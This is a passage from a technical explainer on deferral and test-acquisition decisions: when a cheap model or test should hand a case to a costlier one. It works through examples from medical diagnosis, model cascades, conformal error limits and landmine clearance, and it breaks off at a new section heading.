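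A firm that does not trust its probability estimates can instead try several deferral rates on labeled cases and keep the best one. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a cascade of three models that detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. The most accurate model went first and deferred the items it was least confident about. Accuracy was highest at deferral rates of 20 to 30 percent for three kinds of hallucination, but every rate above zero lowered accuracy for another kind.

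Choosing the best of many settings and reporting its score on the same data overstates its performance. In this study, which compared 36 settings, choosing the setting on one part of the data and scoring it on another lowered accuracy by at most 0.52 points.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

So far the small model has been fixed. In learning to defer, developers train a deferral rule from examples, often together with the model itself. Each example needs the right answer and the answer of the costlier predictor, which this literature calls the expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the usual objective:

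loss = (1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × [expert is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the case is deferred and 0 if the model keeps it, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a price for each call to the expert, and also covers training only the deferral rule while the model stays fixed. The best rule is then the one from the previous section, which defers when the expected gain exceeds the price.

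With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training the two together leads to the same rule. The best model gives the most probable answer to each question, as it would without deferral.

Joint training helps when the small model cannot learn everything. Suppose half of a firm's questions are about billing and half are technical. The small model can learn to answer 75 percent of both kinds correctly, or 90 percent of the billing questions and 50 percent of the technical ones. The larger model is right on 85 percent of both, and the firm treats the price of each call to it as equal to 5 points of accuracy. Trained alone, the small model would learn to answer 75 percent of both kinds, because that gives the higher average (75 against 70). The firm would then do best to defer everything, for a net score of 80 (85 minus 5). With joint training, the small model would learn billing and the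 firm would defer only the technical questions, for a net score of 85 (the average of 90 and 80).

The objective jumps between 0 and 1 and is hard to minimize directly, so developers train with a smooth substitute. Some substitutes lead to wrong choices even with unlimited data. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose an expert and also decide whether to request extra information for that expert. Suppose expert A has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert B has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the information. One natural substitute multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of information. In one version, this amounts to scoring each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two costs,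 which gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The system therefore chooses B, because A's score includes the 0.90 cost of using the information, even though the best choice is not to request it.

### Spending a fixed budget

A hospital with one scanner may be limited by a fixed number of free slots rather than by a price per scan. It should rank patients by the value of a scan and work down the list until the slots run out.

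Suppose 1,000 people have had the blood test, and the hospital has 250 scan slots that cost it nothing to use. With the benefits, harms and accuracy used earlier, a scan is worth 0.18 units to a person with a 20 percent probability of illness, 0.094 at 50 percent, 0.084 at 10 percent, and less to everyone else. The groups at 20 and 50 percent total 250 people, so they get all the slots.

This budget implies a price per scan, which economists call a shadow price. A hospital with unlimited slots would scan the same 250 people if each scan cost between 0.084 and 0.094 units, or $1,675 to $1,875. The hospital can use this price to decide whether to buy more capacity. A 251st scan would go to somebody at 10 percent and would be worth $1,675, so an extra slot is worth buying for $1,000 but not for $2,500. If another ward's budget implies a price of $5,000, moving one slot to that ward would gain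 more than $3,000.

Ranking people by diagnostic uncertainty would select the same 250, but in the wrong order. If the hospital lost half its slots, that ranking would drop people at 20 percent first, although they benefit most.

The hospital does not need precise values for everyone. Under a fixed budget, an estimate only has to put a case on the right side of the cut-off (*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, 2026). The scan could be worth 0.12 instead of 0.18 to people at 20 percent without changing who gets it. The order of the groups at 50 and 10 percent is more sensitive to error, and would reverse if the harm of treating a healthy person were below 0.231 units instead of 0.25. But ranking them wrongly would matter little, because the two groups benefit almost equally.

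When tests cost different amounts, the hospital should rank cases by value per dollar. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) proves that the best policy under an average budget selects cases whose ratio of expected benefit to expected cost is above a threshold, and chooses randomly among cases exactly at the threshold. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) recommends sorting cases by this ratio and funding them in order until the money runs out, without searching for the shadow price.

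Sorting by value per dollar can go wrong when the budget covers only a few cases. Suppose a clinic has $1,000. One patient's test costs $600 and is worth $1,800, and two other patients' tests cost $500 each and are worth $1,250 each. The first test has the highest value per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. The clinic would do better to buy the other two, which are together worth $2,500. With hundreds of cases, the unspent remainder is a small part of the budget, so the problem matters less.

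#### How much a better ranking gains

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, compared several ways of ranking cases for review, using 500 chest X-rays. A model looked for five conditions, and a policy could ask a radiologist to review a fixed share of the cases. For each of the 25 pairings of five radiologists with five conditions, the majority view of the other four radiologists served as the right answer. To rank cases by value, they predicted what the radiologist was likely to say and how much the decision would improve as a result. The table gives the average gain per case over no review when the radiologist reviewed 20 percent of cases. A right decision is worth 1 unit, except in the last column, where finding the condition is worth 5.

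| Ranking | Both errors equally bad | A miss five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the review | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| Closeness to the action threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Learned deferral | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Information the radiologist would add | 0.092 | 0.129 |
| Random | 0.076 | 0.109 |

Deferring the cases closest to the action threshold did nearly as well as estimating the value of each review. It requires no data on the radiologist, so a hospital that has just started to defer cases could reasonably begin with that rule. Learned deferral did much worse than either when both kinds of error were equally bad, although the gap was smaller with a different kind of classifier. Each combination was evaluated on only about 350 images, so this is weak evidence about how learned deferral would do with more data.

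When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the action threshold rose to 83 percent, and few cases came near it. The radiologists knew as much as before, but their knowledge rarely changed the decision, so no ranking gained more than 0.003 units per case. Even choosing with hindsight would have gained only 0.007.

The gains in the middle column are probably larger than most systems would achieve. When both kinds of error counted equally, reviewing half the cases raised accuracy by 33 points, so the model alone must have been wrong on at least 33% of all cases.

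#### Choosing whom to measure in a large cohort

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition*, consider a health system that wants to rank a whole population by risk but can afford an expensive measurement for only some people. They tested several ways of choosing those people, including on about 100,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. The task there was to predict who would develop lupus, an autoimmune disease, and the expensive measurement was of blood proteins.

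Rheude and colleagues' method trains a generative model to produce several plausible versions of each person's missing protein data. It then recalculates the person's risk with each version and gives priority to those whose predicted risk would change most on average. They scored each method by the share of the possible AUROC improvement it achieved, averaged over all budgets. A score of 0 means no improvement over measuring nobody, and 1 means doing as well on average as measuring everyone. Measuring everyone raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72.

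Choosing people by predicted change scored 0.641 and choosing at random scored 0.528. Choosing the most uncertain people and choosing those at highest risk both scored 0.365. These two scores probably match because lupus is so rare that nobody's predicted risk passed 50 percent, which would make the two rankings the same. But on another measure, which gives more weight to the top of the risk list, choosing by uncertainty beat random choice, 0.556 to 0.485.

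A selection made with knowledge of who developed lupus scored 1.14. It beat measuring everyone because the extra data made some people's predictions worse. Perfect deferral beat the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models for the same reason.

The other datasets had artificially missing data, and the averages leave out tasks on which the extra measurement made predictions worse overall. The method's priorities also don't measure the value of a scan. Someone whose predicted risk would rise from 60 to 95 percent gets high priority, although a doctor who treats at a risk of 20 percent or more would treat that person anyway.

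#### When the treatment is limited too

Sometimes there is also a limit on how many cases can be treated. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) considers landmine-clearing teams that can inspect some areas first. Suppose 100 plots each have a 50 percent chance of being mined, and the teams can clear 40. Without inspections, they will clear 20 mined plots on average. If they can inspect 40 plots first, they will on average find and clear 20 mined plots, then clear 20 uninspected plots, of which 10 are mined. The total rises from 20 to 30 because each inspection that finds no mines frees a team to clear another plot.

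Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that when plots differ in risk, teams should clear the riskiest plots without inspection and inspect a band just below them. The band includes the risk level at which teams would stop clearing if they had no inspections. Each additional inspection helps less as the band widens.

In a test on data from a Colombian municipality, about 10 percent of the land contained landmines and teams could clear 10 percent. With the best prediction model tested, inspecting a selected 10 percent of the land raised the share of cleared land that contained mines from 39 to 70 percent. Inspecting the same amount at random raised it only from 35 to 39 percent. The random test used a weaker prediction model, so the choice of areas does not explain the whole difference.

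If one budget pays for both inspecting and clearing, the probability of mines above which teams should clear a plot without inspecting it depends only on the two costs. Inspection saves the clearing cost if the plot has no mines, so it is worthwhile when (1 − p) × clearing cost exceeds the inspection cost, where p is the probability that the plot has mines. If clearing a plot costs $10,000 and inspecting it costs $2,000, teams should clear every plot with p above 80 percent without inspecting it. This limit is the test-treatment threshold for a perfect test.

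### Keeping errors under a limit

A firm may instead have to keep its error rate below a fixed level, such as 10 percent. A confidence cut-off of 90 percent does not ensure this, because the model's confidence may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to set a cut-off with a guarantee, even if the model is badly calibrated.

Suppose the firm has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It records the probability the small model assigned to the right answer for each question and sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. Say the 90th is 0.30. For a new question, the firm keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.30. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model assigns to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90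 percent chance of being among the first 90, in which case the firm keeps the right answer.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) turns this into a deferral rule, in which the cascade answers if the firm keeps only one option and defers if it keeps several. It would answer with probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, and defer with 50, 40 and 10 percent. The cascade accepts a wrong answer only if the firm has dropped the right one, which happens on at most 10 percent of questions. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not yet apply to free text.

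This limit caps errors as a share of all questions, not just those the model answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong. Its errors are 2 percent of all questions, but a customer who receives one of its answers faces a 20 percent chance that it is wrong. Shares of all questions are convenient because they add up across a cascade. A firm can divide a total limit of 10 percent into, say, 6 percent for the small model and 4 percent for the next.

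Sun and colleagues divide a limit among the models in this way. They use one set of questions to construct possible cut-offs, another to choose among them and a third to check that each model stays within its share. If any model fails the check, the firm uses a fallback policy chosen beforehand. A cascade of three models passed on three benchmarks, but the limit was 45 percent, which would be too loose for most uses.

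A conformal guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the cut-off, and it applies only to the average over all cases. A firm could meet a 10 percent error limit while getting almost every easy question right and a third of the hard ones wrong. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) explains that an exact guarantee for every kind of case is generally impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

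### When the policy chooses its own calibration group

For groups fixed in advance, such as patients under and over 60, setting a separate cut-off for each can guarantee an error limit. A hospital might also want one guarantee for patients who had only the blood test and another for those who also had the scan, but the deferral policy decides who is in each of these groups, so they are not fixed in advance.

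Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, proves that a 90 percent guarantee across all cases can fall to zero among the deferred ones if one cut-off determines both which cases get the costlier test and which answers the system accepts afterwards. Similarly, if 90 percent of a school's pupils reach a pass mark and the school puts everyone below it in a separate class, nobody in that class has reached the mark.

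In the example Baghi uses for the proof, the extra test leaves each case's score unchanged. Reusing the cut-off usually does less damage than in that example. On a dataset of video clips, it lowered the share of cases for which the system kept the right answer from 90.1 to 88.8 percent.

Baghi offers two remedies. The first is to decide whom to test without using any number derived from the calibration cases, then set a separate cut-off for each resulting group. The second is to list complete policies in advance and test every combination of policy and group on the calibration cases. The hospital may then choose any policy on the list, as long as it gives no answer in the groups where that policy failed.

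Both remedies need enough cases in each group. In the first, the hospital picks a cut-off using half of a group's cases and checks it on the other half. To be 90 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent, it needs at least 22 answered cases with no errors, because a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a just under 10 percent chance (0.9²²) of getting 22 in a row right. If there is one error, it needs at least 38. Testing many combinations at once requires a stricter standard, and in one of Baghi's examples the minimum rises from 22 to 71.

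#### The heart-attack study

Baghi applied the second remedy to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The system predicted whether a cardiologist had labeled a recording as showing a heart attack. It started with one lead (one view of the heart), added a second, and finally used all eight independent leads of a standard recording. It answered as soon as its confidence reached 90 percent, and gave no answer if its confidence was still lower after all eight. Baghi set an error limit of 10 percent among answered patients at each stage, and checked it on 1,942 patients before the final test on 1,904 others.

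The system answered 71.2 percent of the test patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4 percent of those. It used 48.8 percent of the cost of recording all eight leads for everyone. That figure depends on Baghi's chosen cost scale of 0.1 for the first lead, 1 for two leads and 5 for all eight. The recordings already contained every lead, so the study only simulated the decision to request more.

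Most of the system's errors were missed heart attacks. It gave an answer for 76.7 percent of patients without a heart attack, and 98.5 percent of those answers were correct. It gave an answer for only 53.5 percent of patients with a heart attack, and 65.8 percent of those answers were correct, so it wrongly cleared about a third of the heart-attack patients who got an answer. These rates imply that roughly 80 of its 100 or so errors were missed heart attacks.

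The guarantee held because it covered each stage of testing, not each kind of patient, and counted both kinds of error equally. Separate 10 percent limits for "heart attack" and "no heart attack" answers would not have helped, because about 7 percent of the roughly 1,180 patients whom the system cleared had a heart attack according to the cardiologist. But if missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, treatment is justified above a 5 percent risk, and a doctor who knew only the 7 percent figure should not send these patients home untreated. A hospital that wants an error limit for such a system should therefore derive the limit for "no heart attack" answers from the harm of a missed heart attack, and accept that the system will give an answer for fewer patients.

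## Ordering more than two tests and deciding when to stop

Baghi's system always added heart leads in the same order, so it only had to decide when to stop. A hospital often has several further tests to choose from, with different prices and accuracies. It has to decide which test to do first, what to do after each result, and when to stop testing and act.

### Two tests in sequence

A doctor can use two tests in sequence in two simple ways. The doctor can do the second test only after a positive first result and treat only if both are positive, or do it only after a negative first result and treat if either is positive. Böttcher and Felder analyze both strategies for prostate cancer, where "treating" means taking a biopsy and then treating any cancer it finds.

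The two blood tests are free PSA, which measures how much of a prostate protein circulates unattached to other proteins, and hK2, which measures a related protein. The table also gives likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result multiplies the odds of illness. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio, positive result | Ratio, negative result |
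|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free PSA | 91 percent | 40 percent | 1.52 | 0.23 |
| hK2 | 51 percent | 78 percent | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| Treat if both are positive | 46 percent | 87 percent | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| Treat if either is positive | 96 percent | 31 percent | 1.39 | 0.14 |

The paper's text swaps the two tests' ratios for a positive result, but its table has them right. Of the two tests, hK2 gives stronger evidence of cancer when positive, and free PSA gives stronger evidence against it when negative.

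Suppose 1,000 men each have a 20 percent probability of cancer, and the doctor takes a biopsy only if both tests are positive. If hK2 comes first, 102 of the 200 men with cancer and 176 of the 800 without it test positive, so 278 men go on to free PSA. If free PSA comes first, 662 men go on to hK2. Either way, the same 93 men with cancer and 106 without it have a biopsy, because they test positive on both. The order affects only the number of tests, which is 1,278 if hK2 comes first and 1,662 if free PSA does.

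When the tests have different prices, the doctor can divide each test's price by the chance that its result will end the sequence, and start with the test with the lower figure. Here hK2 ends the sequence for 72 percent of the men and free PSA for 34 percent, so starting with hK2 is cheaper unless it costs more than 2.1 times as much as free PSA.

The order of the tests can greatly affect the cost. Böttcher and Felder also consider three tests for bowel cancer: a $19 stool test for blood, a $649 stool DNA test and a $1,400 colonoscopy. If doctors treat only people who test positive on all three, testing in that order costs an average of $76 for a person with a 2 percent probability of cancer, because only 1.7 percent of such people reach the colonoscopy. The reverse order would identify the same people but cost about $1,540 on average.

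### A full testing rule for prostate cancer

In the prostate example, Böttcher and Felder set the price of each blood test at 1 percent of the benefit of treating a man with cancer. With an action threshold of 26 percent, they compare every sequence of the available tests and find the best one at each probability:

| Probability of cancer | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 12 percent | No test and no biopsy |
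| 12 to 27 percent | hK2, then free PSA if hK2 is positive; biopsy if both are positive |
| 27 to 44 percent | Free PSA alone; biopsy if it is positive |
| 44 to 63 percent | Free PSA, then hK2 if free PSA is negative; biopsy if either is positive |
| Above 63 percent | Biopsy without testing |

The likelihood ratios explain why the best policy changes. For a man who starts at 20 percent, a positive hK2 raises his probability to 37 percent, and a negative free PSA then lowers it to 12 percent, so the second test can change the decision. A negative hK2 lowers his probability to 14 percent, and even a positive free PSA would then raise it only to 19 percent, so he should stop after the first test.

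For a man at 35 percent, no hK2 result could change the decision after free PSA. If free PSA is positive, a negative hK2 would still leave him at 34 percent, above the threshold. If free PSA is negative, a positive hK2 would raise him only to 22 percent, below it. From about 40 percent, a positive hK2 could reverse the decision after a negative free PSA, but the second test is worth its price only from 44 percent.

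Few men in the general population would qualify for any of these tests. In Germany, the ten-year risk of prostate cancer is 6.7 percent at age 75. Böttcher and Felder conclude that testing would be reasonable only for men over 65, and only if the benefit of a biopsy to a man with cancer were more than ten times its harm to a man without it. The tests' accuracy figures come from men who already had raised PSA levels, and the tests may be less accurate in other men.

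### Tests that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two tests assumes conditional independence, meaning that among men with cancer, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's, and the same holds among men without cancer. Böttcher and Felder assume this partly because manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately, and they acknowledge that real results may be correlated.

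Suppose some harmless condition tends to make both tests positive. Free PSA might then be positive for 90 percent of the 176 healthy men with a positive hK2, instead of 60 percent. Of the 278 men with a positive hK2, 27 would have a negative free PSA, and 9 of those would have cancer, which is 34 percent instead of the 12 percent expected if the tests were independent. Since 34 percent is above the threshold, the doctor should take a biopsy whatever free PSA shows, so the second test is worthless. Model cascades have a similar problem. In Bouchard's experiments, a third model seldom helped, partly because some questions are hard for every model.

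### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

The value of information calculated so far is a one-step value, because it assumes that the doctor will act as soon as the result arrives. A doctor with several tests available can calculate this value for each, order the test with the highest value after subtracting its price, update the probability and repeat until no test is worth its price. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first presented in 1991) that this procedure contradicts itself, because it assumes that each test is the last and then considers another.

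The procedure is never wrong to continue, because a test that is worth its price on its own is worth ordering. But it can stop too early. For example, the scan used earlier is worth nothing on its own to a person with a 1 percent probability of illness, because a positive result raises the probability only to 16 percent. Suppose the hospital has a second kind of test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the scan's. If both are positive, the probability of illness is 78 percent, and the doctor should treat.

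Suppose 100 of 10,000 such people are ill and each test costs $100. The scan is positive for 95 of the ill and 495 of the healthy, and only these 590 people get the other test, which is positive for about 90 of the ill and 25 of the healthy. If treating an ill person is worth $20,000 and treating a healthy one loses $5,000, treating everyone who is positive on both tests is worth about $1.68 million. The 10,590 tests cost $1.06 million, so the sequence gains about $62 per person. Someone using a one-step calculation, however, would never order the first test.

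In a more extreme case, neither test helps the doctor on its own. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two measurements, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the answer is yes exactly when they differ. Knowing one leaves the chance of yes at 50 percent, but knowing both settles it. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a measurement costs 0.05, the expected cost is 0.50 for guessing at once, 0.55 for guessing after one measurement, and 0.10 for making both measurements. A one-step rule would guess at once, which has five times the expected cost of making both measurements.

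### Looking further ahead

Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy that takes little computation. If some test is worth its price on its own, the doctor orders the best such test. If none is, the doctor ranks the tests by their one-step values minus their prices, then calculates the value of doing the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its total price, the doctor orders the first test in the ranking and repeats the calculation. With 10 tests, the ranking gives 10 sets to value instead of all 1,023 possible ones.

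The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called the weight of evidence, makes it quicker to value large sets of tests. If the tests are conditionally independent, their weights add up. For the person at 1 percent, the total weight must reach 3.21 to justify treatment. A positive result on either test has a weight of 2.94, so treatment requires two positive results. The total weight of many tests approximately follows a bell curve, which gives the chance of passing the threshold.

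This method counts the price of every test in a set, even though the doctor could stop partway. In the example, the two tests together are worth $168 per person but cost $200, so the method would rule them out. By this method, they would be worthwhile only at $84 or less per test, whereas the sequence that stops after a negative scan is worthwhile at up to $159 per test.

Backward planning finds the best sequence exactly. It starts with the situations in which the doctor has done every test and calculates the value of the best act in each. It then moves to the situations with one test left and compares acting now with paying for that test, and continues in this way back to the start. For the person at 1 percent, with each test costing 0.005 units ($100), the steps are:

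1. After a positive scan, the probability is 16 percent. Acting now is worth 0, and the other test is worth 0.142 minus its price, or 0.137.
2. After a negative scan, the probability is 0.05 percent, and the doctor should stop, which is worth 0.
3. At the start, the chance of a positive scan is 5.9 percent. Ordering the scan is worth 0.059 × 0.137 − 0.005 = 0.003 units, or about $62, so the doctor should order it.

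The best policy is hard to find because there are so many possible situations. Each test can be positive, negative or not yet done, so 10 tests produce 59,049 situations and 20 produce about 3.5 billion. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2011) describes a search that skips situations that cannot be part of the best policy. On five sets of diagnostic data, this search usually found better policies than greedy methods, which choose one test at a time by its immediate merit, and it ran on ordinary desktop computers.

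A thorough search is also more prone to overfitting chance patterns in the data, so Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich restricted theirs. They assume that each result arrives before the doctor chooses the next test, and that a test's price doesn't depend on the order of testing. Hospitals often depart from both assumptions, for example by ordering several blood tests from one sample because this is much cheaper than ordering them separately.

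### When choosing one test at a time is good enough

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, show that greedy choice is nearly as good as the best policy when the measure of progress is adaptively submodular. This means that the expected gain from a test, given the results so far, never increases as more results arrive. Suppose also that no test is expected to reduce progress. If a doctor can do a fixed number of tests, greedy choice then achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the progress the best policy would achieve. If the doctor instead wants to reach a fixed target as cheaply as possible, greedy choice may cost more than the best policy, but the ratio between their costs grows only with the square of a logarithm. Without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation in general, under standard assumptions about computational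 difficulty.

The condition holds for a mechanic whose tests are never wrong and who measures progress by the probability of the faults ruled out. As the mechanic rules out faults, each remaining test has fewer left to eliminate.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of a decision can lack diminishing returns even when the tests are conditionally independent, because it may take several results to justify changing the action. For the person at 1 percent, the scan is worth nothing as the only test, but the other test is worth 0.142 units after a positive scan. The 63 percent guarantee therefore doesn't cover the value that the doctor wants to maximize.

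Many systems instead choose tests by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) shows that information gain also lacks diminishing returns in general, but has them for fixed sets of conditionally independent tests. Even then, it is not adaptively submodular, because the gain can rise after a particular result. In the example, the scan is expected to provide 0.04 bits of information at the start, while the other test would provide 0.43 bits after a positive scan.

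One way around this is to choose tests by a substitute measure that does satisfy the condition. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) uses EC², which rewards a test for separating explanations that call for different actions. The system picks the test with the greatest expected gain in EC² per unit of cost, and its total cost is provably close to the minimum needed to separate all such explanations. This guarantee covers the cost of testing until the right action is clear, but a doctor may do better to act sooner.

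Bingham studies a common rule that subtracts a penalty for price from each test's information gain and orders the test with the highest positive score. In 4,000 cases small enough to solve exactly, the rule came very close to the best value for that penalty. For a problem based on 202,971 hospital admissions, the best policy was too hard to compute, so nobody knows how far the rule fell short. Bingham also found that many other methods ended up ordering no tests once prices counted, as a one-step rule does when no single test is worth its price.

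### Weitzman's rule for choosing among options

Some problems with costly inspections have a simple exact solution, which Martin Weitzman published in 1979. A person can open any of several boxes, paying a price for each, and may keep one prize. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, explain the rule, which gives each box a reservation value σ, defined by price = E[max(prize − σ, 0)]. This is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The person opens the boxes in descending order of σ and stops when the best prize found exceeds every remaining σ. In Weitzman's example, box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability, so its σ is 70. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 20 percent and otherwise nothing, so its σ is 140. The person should open B first, although A has a higher average prize and a lower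 price, because a prize of 240 makes it unnecessary to open A. This order nets 78 on average, against 75 for opening A first and then B.

The rule suits a firm interviewing job candidates or comparing suppliers, where each inspection concerns a different option. It doesn't suit several tests on one patient, because the boxes' contents must be independent and the test results all depend on the same illness. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) adds that Weitzman's model excludes problems in which the payoff depends on everything uncovered, not only the prize taken. The rule also fails if the person may take a box without opening it, as when a firm hires a candidate without an interview. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is then computationally hard. However, a person who decides in advance which boxes to take only after opening them can always achieve at least 80 percent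 of the best result.

### Greedy and far-sighted methods compared

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of methods for active feature acquisition. Greedy methods choose the measurement with the highest information gain for its cost, far-sighted methods plan ahead, and fixed methods take the same measurements for every case. Most of the far-sighted methods used reinforcement learning, which learns a policy by trial and error. The data included handwritten digits, clothing images, medical records and artificial problems, and in most experiments all measurements had the same cost.

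The greedy methods were often among the best. Far-sighted methods had a clear advantage on some datasets, including one from a clinical trial and one of clothing images, when they could stop at a different point for each case. The advantage was smaller when every case had the same budget. The reinforcement learning methods often gave unstable results, and the far-sighted method that did best on these datasets did not use reinforcement learning. For the data on diabetes, bank marketing and deaths in intensive care, taking the same measurements for everyone did about as well as choosing them case by case.

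Schütz and colleagues also built an artificial problem on which greedy choice must fail. One measurement identifies which of several blocks of ten measurements contains useful information, but gives no information about the answer itself. With five blocks, they prove that a greedy method needs 8.9 measurements on average to be certain of the answer, while the best policy needs 3.25. With one block, the figures are 2.4 and 2.25. In the experiments, only one method learned to take the guiding measurement consistently, and it did not always take it first. Planning ahead can therefore help a great deal in theory, but current methods do not reliably find the best plan, even on a problem designed to reward it. A firm could reasonably start with a greedy method and use backward planning on a small set of its tests to check how much worse the greedy method does.

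#### Influenza monitoring

Zhang and colleagues used backward planning on 5,933 records, each covering one US state for one week. The system classified the phase of the influenza epidemic. It had wastewater measurements for free and could buy data on emergency visits (for 1 unit), hospital admissions (1.5), laboratory results (1.2) and a summary of the sources (0.4). These four options have only 16 possible combinations, so the planner could score every combination for every training record. A second model then learned to imitate the planner using only the data bought so far.

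| Method | Average cost | F1 for epidemic phase |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy emergency visits only | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| Backward planning, then imitation | 2.18 | 0.983 |
| Greedy information gain | 2.19 | 0.873 |
| Far-sighted oracle method | 2.36 | 0.879 |
| Buy everything | 4.10 | 0.936 |

The new method beat the other adaptive methods at a similar cost, but the simplest fixed rule came within 0.019 of its F1 at less than half the cost. The fixed rule did better on the other task, predicting whether there should be an alert. Whether the new method is worth using therefore depends on the value of a small gain in F1. Acquiring all the data did worse than acquiring emergency visits alone. Given Good's theorem, this suggests that the models used the extra data imperfectly.

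Imitating a planner that sees complete records is risky because the planner chooses tests using their results, which the imitating model doesn't have in advance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a test costs 0.2 and settles the answer 60 percent of the time, and the system can decline to answer at a loss of 0.3. The planner orders the test only in the 60 percent of cases where it settles the answer. A model that copies the planner's most common choice always orders the test, at an average cost of 0.32, while always declining would cost 0.30.

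Two tests can reduce expected error equally and still differ in value. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and declining incurs a loss of 0.25. Test A always leaves a 20 percent chance of error. Test B settles the answer half the time and otherwise leaves a 40 percent chance of error, also averaging 20 percent. A system that must answer would gain 0.30 from either test. Without a test, a system that may decline will do so, losing 0.25. After test A it answers, with an expected loss of 0.20, so A is worth 0.05. After test B it answers without error half the time and declines otherwise, for an average loss of 0.125, so B is worth 0.125. At a price of 0.08 per test, only B is worth buying for this system.

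#### Device diagnosis

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, compared choosing tests by value with choosing them by information gain. They simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that accept some settings and reject others. A controller with a faulty description of these rules had to complete 64 jobs on each device. It could buy up to four tests per device, and it also learned from the jobs themselves. It could always complete a job with an expensive backup. Choosing by value meant picking the test expected to save the most on the remaining jobs.

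The controller kept every possible correction that fitted its observations. In one version, it gave half the weight to a correction written by a language model and spread the rest evenly. In the other, it weighted all the corrections equally.

| Choice of tests | Total cost, half the weight on the language model's correction | Total cost, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| By value | 8,069 | 7,978 |
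| By information gain | 8,216 | 7,921 |
| At random (average) | 8,347 | 8,060 |
| No tests | 8,500 | 7,960 |

With half the weight on the language model's correction, choosing tests by value cost less than choosing by information gain on 15 of the 24 devices. Its total cost was also lower, but without two of the devices, information gain had the lower total. With equal weights, choosing by value cost more on 14 devices and less on 8, and it cost more in total than buying no tests. One possible reason is that the value calculation did not fully account for what the controller would learn from ordinary work without buying tests.

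This is weak evidence for either way of choosing tests. The weights mattered more, since equal weights with no tests cost less than the other weights with the best choice of tests. The study also provides little evidence about when to stop, because the controller used all four tests on every device however it chose them.

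## Comparing the policy with always, never and random requests

In the influenza study above, a rule that always bought the same data source performed nearly as well as the best adaptive method at less than half the cost. A deferral policy takes work to build and maintain, so a hospital or firm should check that it does better than rules that need no signal. It also helps to know how much any policy could improve on those rules.

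### Four baselines

A selective policy has to beat both never requesting the costlier test (acquire-none) and always requesting it (acquire-all), so the relevant comparison is with whichever of the two does better at the current price. A policy that beats acquire-none shows that the test is worth its price for at least some cases, and one that also beats acquire-all shows that choosing cases is better than testing everyone.

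Random deferral requests the costlier test for as many cases as the policy does, but chooses them at random. Both spend the same amount on that test, so any difference in results comes from the signal the policy uses to choose cases. Random deferral doesn't need to be simulated, because deferring a random 30 percent of cases gives, on average, 30 percent of acquire-all's gain over acquire-none. A policy can beat acquire-none and still do worse than random deferral, because a cheap, useful test helps even when it is given to the wrong people. If the signal itself costs money, a fair comparison adds that amount to random deferral's budget for extra requests.

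An oracle knows the true answer in each case and what the costlier test would show, and it requests the test only when the benefit would exceed the price. Nobody can build one, but it shows the most that a real policy could gain. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the oracle gives each problem to the cheapest model that solves it. If no model does, it uses the cheapest one to avoid paying more for another failure.

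### The baselines in a cohort of 1,000 people

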